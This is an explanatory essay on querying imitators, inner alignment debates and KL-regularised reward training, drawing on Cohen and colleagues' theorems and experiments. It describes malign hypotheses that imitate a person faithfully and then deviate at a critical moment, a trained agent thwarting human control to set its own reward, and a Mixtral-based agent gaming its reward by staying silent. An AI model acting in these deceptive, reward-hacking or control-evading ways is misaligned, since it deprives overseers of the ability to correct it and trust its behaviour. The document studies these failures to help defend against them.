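Hypothesis C has a share of 0.05, which is below α, so the machine drops it. The machine then takes each action with the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives it, which is 0.6 for paying and 0.1 for holding. It asks the accountant with probability 0.3. If it asks and the accountant pays, the hypotheses' weights become 0.81, 0.19 and 0. If the machine chooses for itself, the weights don't change, so its own errors never count as evidence about the accountant.

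With α at 0.01, the machine would keep hypothesis C. It would then never pay on its own, because C gives paying a probability of 0. It would ask 90% of the time. A smaller α makes the machine safer but takes up more of the accountant's time.

Now suppose that a malign hypothesis has 99.9% of the weight and the true model of the accountant has 0.1%. Their predictions have agreed for years, but now the malign hypothesis predicts with certainty that the accountant will send the company's savings to an unknown account, and the true model predicts with certainty that they will not. An imitator that draws from the mixture would almost certainly send the money. The querying imitator, with any α below 0.001, keeps both hypotheses, finds no action that both support, and asks the accountant what to do. The accountant refuses to send the money, so the malign hypothesis loses all its weight.

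### Five theorems

Cohen and colleagues prove five theorems about this imitator. All of them assume realizability, so the demonstrator's true policy is on the list with some prior weight w. Let A be the number of available actions, θ the query probability at a given step, and

S = A × (24/w + 12) / α³.

The theorem on limited querying is

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ S.

The query probability therefore shrinks toward zero, although the machine may never stop making queries. For example, if θ were 1/√t at step t, the sum of θ³ would be finite, but the machine would make about 2,000 queries in its first million steps and about 20,000 in its first hundred million.

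The next theorem concerns the danger that the machine drops the true policy:

probability that the kept set always contains the true policy ≥ 1 − α/w.

If w is 0.001 and α is 0.00001, this probability is at least 99%. The proof tracks the inverse of the true policy's posterior weight, which starts at 1,000 in this case. While the demonstrator supplies the data, this number does not rise on average. The chance that it ever reaches 100,000, a hundred times its starting value, is therefore at most 1%.

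The remaining theorems apply as long as the true policy stays in the kept set. The theorem on convergence is

expected sum of gap³ over all steps ≤ S / (1 − α/w),

where the gap is the difference between the person's action probabilities and those with which the machine acts on its own, added up over the actions. The gap cannot exceed θ, because none of the machine's probabilities is higher than the person's and the whole shortfall goes into queries. If hypothesis A in the invoice example is true, the gap is 0.3, all of it from paying.

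The fourth theorem compares whole histories, including the steps at which the machine asked:

KL divergence over the first t steps ≤ S^(1/3) × t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w).

The right side grows more slowly than t, so the average divergence per step goes to zero. The divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in Solomonoff's theorem. It measures how surprising the machine's history would be to someone who expected the person's history, so it would be infinite if the machine could do something the person never would.

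The last theorem limits events that the person would be unlikely to cause. At any step, the machine may take an action by itself, with at most the person's probability, or the person may take it after a query. Together,

chance of the action ≤ (1 + θ) × the chance that the person would take it.

In the invoice example, the chance of a hold rises from 0.10 to 0.13. A malign hypothesis that predicted a hold with certainty could raise the chance to 0.19. But the machine would then ask the accountant 90% of the time, and the answer would probably refute the hypothesis.

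Over many steps these factors multiply. Let q be the probability of an event within t steps if the person acts throughout, and p its probability when the machine acts. The proof shows that

p × e^(−(t²S/p)^(1/3)) ≤ q,

and the theorem solves this for p. As q goes to zero, so does p, although very slowly. Cohen and colleagues point out that earlier theories assume a limit on how bad any outcome can be. They would worry far more about an event whose probability rose from one in a billion to 1% than about one that rose from 1% to 2%, since people may have very good reasons for avoiding what they almost never do.

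### Why disagreement dies out

Each query tests the hypotheses at a point where they disagree, so some of them usually lose weight. The proof begins with the weighted average of the n highest-ranked hypotheses. If the predictor sees all the data, the expected sum of this average's squared errors is at most 6/w + 3. If the average of the top ten and the average of the top nine are both accurate, the tenth hypothesis must be accurate too, unless its weight is so small that it hardly affects the average. The rule for keeping hypotheses excludes such small weights and keeps at most 1/α hypotheses. When every kept hypothesis is close to the truth, they are all close to each other, so little probability is left over for queries.

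The imitator sees the person's choice only when it asks, which happens with probability θ. A limit on the sum of θ² therefore becomes a limit on the sum of θ × θ², which is why the first theorem has a cube.

A hypothesis that diverges late may cause no queries for ten million steps. When it does diverge, the resulting disagreement makes the machine query again. The theorem limits the total amount of querying over the machine's lifetime, but it doesn't give a step after which querying stops.

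### A travel agent with fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each recommendation, the agent decides whether the restaurant should have each of four features: many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and a photogenic setting. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes 3¹², or 531,441, possible agents, and the imitator has to learn which one it is imitating. A client leaves once the recommendations fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times better than the client's own.

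The simulation lasted 32,768 steps, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs with different random seeds, the imitator asked the agent an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients request a restaurant at three of every eight steps, or about 12,300 times per run, so the imitator asked about roughly 4% of the recommendations.

After 1,000 steps of one run, the kept hypotheses still disagreed about the probability of one combination of features for the second client, with values ranging from 0.11 to 0.44. The hypothesis with the most weight gave it 0.22. The imitator used the lowest value, 0.11, and left the rest of the probability for queries.

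The experiment shows that the algorithm can be far more efficient than its theorems guarantee. But the experiment is an easy case, because the true agent is on the list and the wrong hypotheses constantly make visibly wrong recommendations. None of them imitates the agent perfectly until an important moment and then deviates, so the experiment doesn't test the situation people worry about with ideal predictors.

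### How loose are the bounds?

With two actions, w at 0.001 and α at 0.00001, S is about 4.8 × 10¹⁹. A machine that took one action a second could query at every step for 1.5 trillion years without exceeding the first theorem's bound. For the travel agent, if all 531,441 hypotheses start with equal weight, S is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The sum of θ³ in the experiment was far below this, because it cannot exceed the expected number of queries, which was around 487.

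Solomonoff's limit grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, but S grows with 1/w itself and with 1/α³. Because α must be smaller than w, S grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. For a 1,000-bit demonstrator, S has more than 1,200 digits. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and do not know whether a better rate is possible.

The bound on unlikely events is just as loose. With the same w and α and a period of 1,000 steps, the theorem guarantees that a disaster has at most a 1% chance when the machine acts only if its probability when the person acts is below about 10 to the power of −730 million. A cruder argument gives a much better bound here. The factor 1 + θ is never more than 2, so 1,000 steps can multiply a probability by at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and a probability of about 10⁻³⁰³ when the person acts would be low enough. If the query probabilities add up to no more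 than 5 in every history that leads to the disaster, its probability is multiplied by at most e⁵, or about 148.

The guarantee is strong for actions that the person would never take. The true policy gives such an action zero probability, so the machine cannot take it while that policy is in the kept set, and the person will not take it when asked. Over the machine's whole future, the chance of a catastrophe that requires such an action is at most α/w, or 1% in this example. This bound holds from the first step, before the machine has learned anything about the person, and does not depend on S.

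Initial training on demonstrations can improve the other bounds. The machine first queries at every step for a while, and the resulting posterior weights then serve as the prior weights in the analysis. If policies holding half of the rival weight confidently predict the wrong action at each step, the true policy's weight nearly doubles each time. Ten such steps would raise it from 0.001 to about 0.5. The builders could then set α at 0.005 and keep the 99% guarantee, and S would fall from 4.8 × 10¹⁹ to just under a billion.

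This works only for hypotheses whose predictions differ from the person's behaviour during training. Cohen and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, in which one rival hypothesis errs at the first step, another at the second, and so on, so the true policy's weight rises very slowly. Training would not lower the weight of malign hypotheses that diverge only after training ends.

### Does this solve the inner alignment problem?

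A learning process may select a model with goals of its own, which AI safety researchers call the inner alignment problem. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post announcing the paper, Michael Cohen (2021) argued that the construction limits what such a model could accomplish.

Evan Hubinger first objected that the paper assumed the problem away by making the learner a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that Bayesian updating itself selects models, and could select a simulated civilization that predicts well until it has a chance to deceive. Hubinger withdrew the objection and became more enthusiastic about the paper, but still thought most of the danger lies in the ways real training differs from Bayesian updating.

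Paul Christiano focused on the number of queries. In his hard case, a machine faces 1,000 decisions with 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, of which one is true. At one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all 999 bad hypotheses make the same catastrophic prediction. At each of the others, only one bad hypothesis makes a wrong prediction. Every decision therefore has one hypothesis that differs from the rest, and because it might be the true one, the machine has to ask every time. The number of queries is then about 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis, and Christiano thought that w might be below 2 to the power of −100 trillion for the true model of a person.

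Cohen agreed about the hard case but thought it very unlike the start of real learning. Most wrong hypotheses are wrong about ordinary things, so each early observation should remove a large share of them, and the number of queries at this stage grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. The remaining hypotheses could predict the person perfectly but err on purpose. In Cohen's view, the number of later queries depends on the weight of these treacherous hypotheses relative to the true one.

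Vanessa Kosoy sketched a simpler algorithm that makes this precise for two actions and hypotheses without randomness. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ and the malign hypotheses together have at most ε. The machine discards everything lighter than δ. It then acts when the prior weight of the surviving hypotheses on one side exceeds the weight on the other by more than ε, or when nothing is left on the other side. Otherwise it asks. The number of queries is roughly

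log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

While much more than ε of the weight remains, the machine asks only when the hypotheses are almost evenly divided, so each answer removes about half of them. After that, each answer removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least δ, and only about ε/δ of those can remain. If ε is one in a thousand and δ is one in a million, the machine asks about 1,010 times.

Christiano accepted that this settled the question for people who act without randomness, and expected something like ε²/δ² for people whose actions are partly random. But he thought there was a significant probability that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He argued that if the models are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising for the true one to need 100 more bits than a treacherous one. That would allow about 10³⁰ queries, far more than any person could answer.

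Cohen pointed out that a single treacherous hypothesis takes only one query to remove, however much weight it has. Christiano replied that there would be many of them. If one treacherous program is 100 bits shorter than the true one, adding meaningless bits to it gives about 2¹⁰⁰ variants that are still no longer than the true program. One query removes every hypothesis that makes the same error at the same step, so these variants are a problem only if they err at different times, and the dispute turned to whether they would.

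Cohen expected treacherous hypotheses to cluster around the most important moments. Spreading out would wear down the operators' patience, but each hypothesis would suffer from its own failure and gain nothing from the exhaustion it helped to cause. Christiano answered that if the operators can answer a billion queries and face two billion competent hypotheses, at least one of the best two billion opportunities must have at most an even chance of triggering a query, and a competent hypothesis would use it. Cohen replied that the operators do not have to choose which moments to guard, because disagreement among the hypotheses triggers the query. Cohen seems to me right about the algorithm as written, which has no limit on queries, but Christiano's argument applies if the operators eventually stop answering or raise α to reduce the number of queries.

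Hubinger suggested that deceptive hypotheses might cooperate by imitating the person perfectly until the true model has dropped out of the kept set, and then all deviate at once. The second theorem shows that this is unlikely if α is small enough, because the true model's inverse weight doesn't rise on average. If α is too large, it could happen almost immediately.

### When the true model is missing

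In a comment under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the researcher Koen Holtman showed what happens when α is too large. Suppose the machine has 10 billion equally weighted hypotheses. The true one describes an agent that wants to make paperclips, as the demonstrator does. All the others describe agents that have different goals and understand their situation. The demonstrator has a hammer and will smash the machine if it misbehaves, so these other agents behave perfectly until the demonstrator is distracted and killing him serves all their goals.

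With α at 10⁻⁴, the machine keeps only 10,000 hypotheses, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that the true one is among them. The kept hypotheses all predict the attack, so the machine doesn't ask. With α below 10⁻¹⁰, it keeps all 10 billion, including the true one, which predicts something else, so the machine asks. A low query rate is therefore no evidence of safety, since a machine that has dropped the true hypothesis may also ask very little.

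The builders have to choose α without knowing w. Cohen and colleagues advise setting it a few orders of magnitude below w, but they have no general method for estimating w, which depends entirely on the prior. Suppose malign hypotheses outweigh the true model by a factor of 2⁵⁰ after ordinary errors have eliminated all other hypotheses. Then α has to be below one in a million billion just to keep the true model, and about a hundred times smaller than that for the 99% guarantee.

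All of this assumes that the true model is on the list. Michael Cohen considered this reasonable for imitation because the imitator can be larger than the person it models. AI safety researcher Abram Demski disagreed in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021). If the best available model is only an approximation, a malign hypothesis may predict the person slightly better. An advantage of 0.01 bits per query would multiply the malign hypothesis's relative weight by about a million after 2,000 queries, and the approximation could fall out of the kept set even though it was as accurate as before. Cohen and colleagues concede that some mismatch is inevitable in practice. They think it plausible that the imitator would still avoid disasters that the best approximation avoids, but they do not prove it.

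### Asking has effects too

Demski's most serious objection was that malign hypotheses would still influence when the machine asks for help. One of them could disagree at a chosen moment and make a self-driving car request help during an emergency manoeuvre. The accountant's imitator might ask about an urgent payment while the accountant is asleep. Even when the answer is harmless, waiting for it can change what happens. Demski doubted that a period of safe training would remove the danger, because nobody can compute how long the machine would need before it stopped asking.

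The theorems about whole histories rule out such effects by assuming fairness, which means that the surroundings respond only to the decision and not to who made it. A supplier who reacts to the delay that a query causes violates this assumption. The person's policy must also stay the same. An accountant who grows careless because the machine now handles most invoices no longer follows the policy that the machine learned, and may approve a transfer they would once have refused.

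Kosoy replied to Demski that a machine of this kind would be a first stage, used to design a better one and not to drive a car. That restriction seems sensible, because researchers can usually wait for an answer. Christiano raised the related problem that when many machines work together, a single difficult situation might cause all the cautious ones to stop and ask at once. Kosoy also noted that the theorems cover only the machine's official outputs. They do not cover hypotheses that affect the world through physical side effects of the computation, such as exploiting a flaw in the hardware.

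The algorithm also takes a great deal of computing power. It becomes computable if the list contains only programs with a fixed limit on running time per step, but the machine still has to evaluate every kept hypothesis before each action, and there may be up to 100,000 of them when α is 0.00001. Demski gave a conservative count of the models needed to include an exact copy of one brain. Even if a person had only 100 neurons, each with ten relevant settings, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities.

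### Later results

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces Bayesian inference with an assumption about similarity. In each situation, the machine may ask a mentor, who chooses actions by a fixed rule. By assumption, if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the added risk at most a constant L times the distance between the two. If L is 0.01 and the distance is 0.1, copying the earlier action adds at most 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe.

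Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case a machine must either keep asking its mentor for help at a constant rate or face near-certain catastrophe. This is compatible with the theorem on limited querying because their result allows a mentor that is harder to learn from for each longer period. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda instead fix the demonstrator first, and their bound gets worse as that demonstrator's prior weight falls.

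The outlook is better if the mentor's rule belongs to a class that a machine could learn when mistakes are harmless. One sufficient condition is that an adversary could force only a limited number of mistakes on the best possible learner. The total extra risk of catastrophe and the rate of queries then both go to zero as the planned period grows. The total risk matters because a machine with an average risk of one in 100,000 per step would still cause about ten disasters on average in a million steps if it could keep running after each one.

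The class of all computable rules is too rich to meet this condition, so the result does not apply to the universal imitator. The result also shifts much of the difficulty to the measure of distance. The machine will refer a new kind of fraudulent invoice to the accountant only if the measure places it far from the thousands of honest invoices it resembles. Plaut and colleagues do not require the machine to know the right measure in detail, but there must be a measure for which the assumption holds with a reasonable L.

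*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to machines that also have to earn rewards in a world where some mistakes are permanent. The machine mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks for help in unfamiliar situations. As before, the share of steps on which it asks goes to zero. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) also limits how often the machine asks an expert, but for tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps. These results cover different settings, so they do not tighten the bounds for an imitator with a universal list of hypotheses.

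*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rule for keeping hypotheses outside imitation, in a guardrail that checks actions another AI proposes. The paper compares the method to consulting a committee of experts when one member has the correct theory but nobody knows which. A majority vote could miss a danger that only this member sees, so the guardrail uses the most pessimistic forecast of harm among the plausible theories and rejects an action if that forecast is too high. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior weight, the true theory remains among the plausible theories forever with probability at least 1 − δ. A malign theory could then block useful actions by forecasting harm, but it could not get a dangerous action approved when the true theory's forecast of harm is too high.

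## What happens when an imitator is then trained to earn reward?

A querying imitator can do little that the person it imitates could not. Developers of language models usually want more, so they train in two stages. The system first learns to predict human text, which makes it a kind of imitator. It then attempts tasks, and training adjusts it to earn more reward, a numerical score for its behaviour. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs, or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

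The score rarely matches exactly what the designers want, and a system that pursues it hard enough may exploit the difference. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares such a system to a bear cub that performs tricks for fish. Once the bear is grown and knows its strength, it can take the fish from the trainer's hand. A capable machine might take over the computer that records its reward, and then try to stop anyone from switching it off. As a precaution, many developers penalise the system for behaving differently from the imitator it started as.

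### Reward minus a penalty

Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, part of a course on training language models, gives the usual objective as

reward − β × KL(trained policy ‖ base policy).

The base policy is the imitator, and β is the penalty for each nat of divergence from it (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The divergence measures how much more the trained policy's actions would surprise someone, on average, if they predicted those actions with the base policy rather than with the trained policy itself.

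The policy that does best on this objective multiplies the base policy's probability for each response by e^(reward/β), then rescales them to add up to 1. For example, the accountant's imitator might send a late-paying customer a polite reminder 90% of the time and a threat 10% of the time. Threatened customers pay sooner, so the reward might be 1 for a threat and 0 for a reminder. The chance of a threat then rises to 23% if β is 1 and to 94% if β is 0.2. A response with zero probability under the base policy stays at zero, however high its reward.

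A small limit on the trained policy's KL divergence from the base policy restrains it substantially but not completely. If the base policy gives an event probability q, making that event certain requires a divergence of ln(1/q) nats, which is 20.7 nats for a one-in-a-billion event. With a limit of 1 nat, the trained policy could raise that event's probability to about 6%, and with a limit of 0.1 nats, to about 0.7%.

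Some alternatives are worse, such as a limit on total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. A limit of 1% would allow a 1% chance of a catastrophe that the person would never cause. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximise expected reward become more likely, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the person.

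The KL penalty can also fail when the base policy is perfect. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that enormous overestimates are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose the base policy gives one absurd answer a probability of one in a billion, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at a million. Raising its probability to one in a thousand adds only about 0.013 nats to the KL divergence but adds 1,000 to the expected reward. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, for which a penalty can work well, but they warned that the errors in future sources of reward might not be light-tailed.

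In ordinary use, the penalty does seem to help. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that, with a standard reward model, policies performed much better when trained with the penalty than without it. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that a well-tuned penalty kept training stable and the policy close to its starting point, while a method with no reference policy was fragile. But a reply in the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suggests that the penalty mostly keeps individual sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model could write fluent paragraphs that lead up to blatant cheating.

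### Close to the imitation but far from the person

The penalty may keep the trained policy close to the imitator, but the imitator only approximates the person. KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies being compared. Imitation learning makes KL(person ‖ imitator) small and the penalty makes KL(trained policy ‖ imitator) small, but safety depends on KL(trained policy ‖ person).

Cohen and colleagues need only two lines to show that the last can be infinite when the others are tiny. Suppose the accountant would never send the company's savings to an unknown account, but the imitator gives this a probability of 1% and the trained policy does the same. Then:

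- KL(person ‖ imitator) = ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats
- KL(trained policy ‖ imitator) = 0
- KL(trained policy ‖ person) is infinite, because the trained policy sometimes does what the person never does.

The imitator's error is hardly visible in its predictions, because assigning a 1% probability to something that doesn't happen barely increases its prediction loss. But if sending the money earns a high reward, training can raise the probability of sending it from 1% to 100% with a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats from the original imitator.

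### After something new happens

One might hope that a universal imitator with a long record would assign such actions a probability far below 1%. The paper's main theorem concerns what happens after an event that has not occurred before in the history. An event is anything a program can recognise from the history, such as the first time the machine's next action is likely to send an email to the White House.

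Let U be a rule that scores each possible history from 0 to 1, such as the total reward divided by the maximum possible, so the enormous rewards that Kwa and colleagues studied cannot arise. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, and let v be any score below the best expected score the machine could achieve. Then there is a policy whose expected score exceeds v and for which

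KL(policy ‖ universal imitator) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(history)) + d bits.

Each K is the length of a shortest program, ξ(history) is the probability the predictor assigned to everything so far, and d is a constant that covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. The divergence covers all the machine's actions up to a fixed horizon, under the observations that make the divergence largest. The right-hand side does not depend on whether the demonstrators were honest.

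The proof pairs every hypothesis with a copy that switches to seeking reward:

1. Take any hypothesis, and write a program that behaves like it until E happens, then searches for a policy with an expected score above v and follows that policy. The new program is longer by at most Δ bits, where Δ is the sum of the four terms above.
2. The copy's prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
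3. The original and the copy make the same predictions until E happens, so the data cannot change the ratio of their weights.
4. The posterior weights of all the hypotheses add up to 1, so their switching copies together hold at least 2^(−Δ).
5. After E, all the copies predict the same reward-seeking policy. The imitator therefore gives any future series of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that this policy gives it, which limits the KL divergence to Δ bits.

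The copies are late-diverging hypotheses, and the list includes them because it includes every program. Unlike Christiano's argument, the proof does not require intelligent beings in other universes.

The term with v is there because the search needs a number to determine when to stop. That number can have a short description. If the record so far carries ten million bits of surprise, its probability is 2 to the power of −10,000,000, and a program can encode that exponent in about 33 bits. Another seven bits are enough to set a target within 1% of the best possible score.

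For the other terms, suppose U and E take 30 bits each and d is 100. Then Δ is 200 bits, or 139 nats. Spread over a million actions, that is 0.00014 nats per action. A developer who allowed 0.001 nats per action would allow seven times what the machine needs to abandon the person's behaviour completely.

Without reward training, this would hardly matter. If the switching copies held only their guaranteed share of the weight, an imitator that drew its actions from the mixture would start to follow them with a probability of about 10^(−60). Reward training searches for whatever scores well, so it can find a possibility that random draws would almost never reach. Reward-seeking is also possible with a smaller budget. A policy that becomes a reward-seeker with probability p, and otherwise keeps imitating, uses at most p × Δ of the budget, so with these numbers a budget of 2 bits allows a 1% chance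 of reward-seeking.

The machine uses up to 200 bits of its budget in this way only once. After its first few reward-seeking actions, the imitator gives the switching copies more weight and assigns higher probability to further reward-seeking actions, so later ones use very few bits. This step depends on the imitator conditioning on its own actions. If it treated them as interventions, the copies' weight would stay low, and the machine might have to use up to 200 bits again at every action that only the copies predict, which would exhaust most budgets very quickly.

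The machine can also save its budget by imitating the base policy perfectly until an unprecedented event occurs. Suppose that seeking reward then earns an extra 0.5 per step for a million steps, or 500,000 in total. If training uses a penalty instead of a fixed budget, the switch incurs a penalty of 139 × β, so β would have to exceed about 3,600 for the penalty to outweigh the gain.

The theorem shows that a nearly optimal policy is permitted. This is dangerous only if the machine is capable enough to find such a policy and nearly maximal reward requires something unsafe. Cohen and colleagues consider a machine in the real world that could get the highest possible reward forever by thwarting human control and setting the reward itself. If careful bookkeeping already earned the accountant's machine close to the maximum, the theorem would not imply any danger.

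### Why more data help so slowly

The number of recorded human actions doesn't appear in the bound. A longer record matters only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the next unprecedented one takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest event that was new to you in your second month of life with the simplest one that was new to you last month.

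They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses events of the form "step T has arrived". For example, after a million steps, the machine will soon reach step 2^20, whose exponent takes five bits to write. After a trillion steps, it will soon reach step 2^40, whose exponent takes six. A million times as much data therefore increases the complexity of this kind of event by about one bit.

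This does not contradict the convergence theorem. With more data, the imitator's total remaining error in predicting the person goes to zero, but a group of hypotheses with a weight of 10^(−60) barely affects that error. The same weight is enough for a reward-seeker that is allowed to diverge from the imitator by 200 bits. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants a base policy to restrain a goal-directed agent should not try to approximate ideal Bayesian imitation.

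### A teacher who says nothing

Nobody can run the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model from 2023 that had learned only to predict text. The trained agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens (word fragments).

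Mixtral was also the base policy. An ordinary per-token penalty was hard to tune because the agent either ignored it after finding a high-reward strategy or never learned anything. Cohen and colleagues therefore fixed a KL budget for the whole episode and built a network that could not exceed it and that set how much of the remaining budget to use on each token. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it learned to earn much less reward than the others.

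The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to give an empty reply, which the scoring model gave a neutral 0.5. Empty turns are short, so many more of them fit into an episode. If an ordinary exchange took 40 tokens and a silent one took eight, an episode of perfect replies would earn at most 6, while an episode of silence would earn 16.

When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the imitator, the agent could switch to silence early in the episode and then stay silent with almost no further divergence. It also changed from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. Ten nats were too few to change the spacing or make every turn empty, but the agent used nearly all of them to move towards silence and partly succeeded. In both cases, most of the divergence occurred in the first few responses.

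GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The first figure in each cell below is how often it chose the first policy named, and the second is how often it chose the other.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent and base model | 11.3% and 88.7% | 4.0% and 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and base model | 15.3% and 84.7% | 29.0% and 71.0% |
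| 20-nat agent and 10-nat agent | 17.7% and 82.3% | 14.3% and 85.7% |

The margins of error range from 2.2 to 5.1 percentage points. More reward training made the teacher both worse and simpler.

Cohen and colleagues also trained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total divergence budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Despite the lower average, the 10-nat agents left about the same share of turns empty as before, and the 20-nat agents left a larger share empty. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

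With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can show in every conversation a behaviour that the base model shows in one in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from the people who wrote the training text than from the model that imitated them. Their guess is plausible, but nobody counted the silent teachers in Mixtral's training data. Text from the web includes broken transcripts with blank turns, so the real frequency could be higher than it seems.

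The experiment supports most of the theorem's reasoning. The imitator gave some probability to behaviour that people would hardly ever show, and it was especially slow to rule out a simple pattern. Reward training exploited this and incurred most of the penalty at the start. The experiment did not test the claim that nearly optimal policies are simple because a short program can search for them, since silence would be simple even if it earned no reward. The conversations also contained no unprecedented event for the agent to wait for, and Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian predictor. Cohen and colleagues say that both the base model and the training process were too weak to show the full failure.

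### Developers are dropping the penalty

When the paper first appeared in 2024, its abstract said that all the leading language models used KL regularisation to a predictive base policy. By 2026, this was no longer true of many open systems. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained without the KL penalty and says that recent large open systems have converged on leaving it out. Lambert reports that *GLM-5* (2026) removed it to speed up improvement, and that the recipes for the Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have no reference policy.

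Lambert's explanation is that automatic checks, such as tests of whether code works, are much harder to over-optimise than reward models. Lambert worked on one project that trained agents to use a computer's command line. In that project, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero. Many of these systems instead limit how far the policy drifts from the version that generated the latest training data. This keeps training stable but doesn't keep the policy close to human behaviour, because both versions can move away from it together.

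The theorem doesn't apply to training without the penalty, but dropping the penalty also removes a restraint that the theorem shows is already too weak. Lambert also describes evidence that reward training tends to find solutions close to the starting model, even without a penalty. This is only limited reassurance, because the silent teachers were also close to their base model.

### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

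The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is to keep the penalty but change the base policy. In place of the ordinary mixture, they use the querying imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. As long as the true model of the person is among its kept hypotheses, that imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. The penalty compares the trained policy's probabilities with the base policy's, and lowering the latter can only increase the divergence, so

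KL(trained policy ‖ querying imitator) ≥ KL(trained policy ‖ person).

Any policy whose divergence from the querying imitator is within a given budget is therefore within the same budget when measured from the person. In the invoice example, where the kept hypotheses gave payment probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, a policy that always pays has a divergence of ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, from the querying imitator. If the 0.9 is correct, its divergence from the accountant is 0.11 nats. If the accountant would never send the savings to an unknown account, the true model gives that action zero probability, so no policy within a finite budget can ever take it. The switching copies may still be on the list, but they can't raise the probability of any action to which the true model gives zero probability.

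Cohen and colleagues summarise regularising to the ordinary imitator as "don't do anything I wouldn't do", which excludes an action only if the machine is sure that the person wouldn't take it. The new rule, "don't do anything I mightn't do", also excludes actions that the person might never take.

The trained policy must also be free not to act. In the invoice example, the querying imitator's probabilities for paying and holding add up to only 0.7. A policy that always had to choose between them would use at least 0.36 nats on that step, so 28 such steps would use up a budget of 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues would let the policy leave the choice to the person, and would score interrupted histories at zero so that the policy acts whenever its budget allows.

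The guarantee still depends on a realistic list of hypotheses and a small enough α, and training could still make the person's rare actions more common. The penalty also limits how far the machine can improve on people. For example, a useful new way of organising the accounts might involve steps that no accountant would have taken, and the penalty would discourage those steps as well as dangerous ones. Cohen and colleagues accept this limit and aim for performance that is somewhat superhuman without being catastrophic.

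They have not tested the remedy, because nobody knows a practical way to approximate the querying imitator. They mention using several neural networks in place of the hypotheses it keeps, but are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every important possibility.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, independently developed a practical method based on a similar idea. It draws an answer from one of k models at random, then accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k. For example, with three models and s equal to two, if one model gives an answer a probability of 0.9 and the other two give it 0.001, the method accepts that answer about once in every 300 times it is drawn. After R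 failed attempts, the method gives no answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are.

In one test, two sources produced ordinary images and a third hid a fictitious credit card number in each of its images. Across 30 prompts, the method never returned an image with a hidden number. It gave no answer 37% of the time with R at 1 and always gave one with R at 4. Long texts are harder, because even safe language models may give very different probabilities to the same page, and their overlap can shrink exponentially with its length. The method also needs models that don't share the same fault, and several models trained on similar text might all predict that a silent teacher will stay silent.

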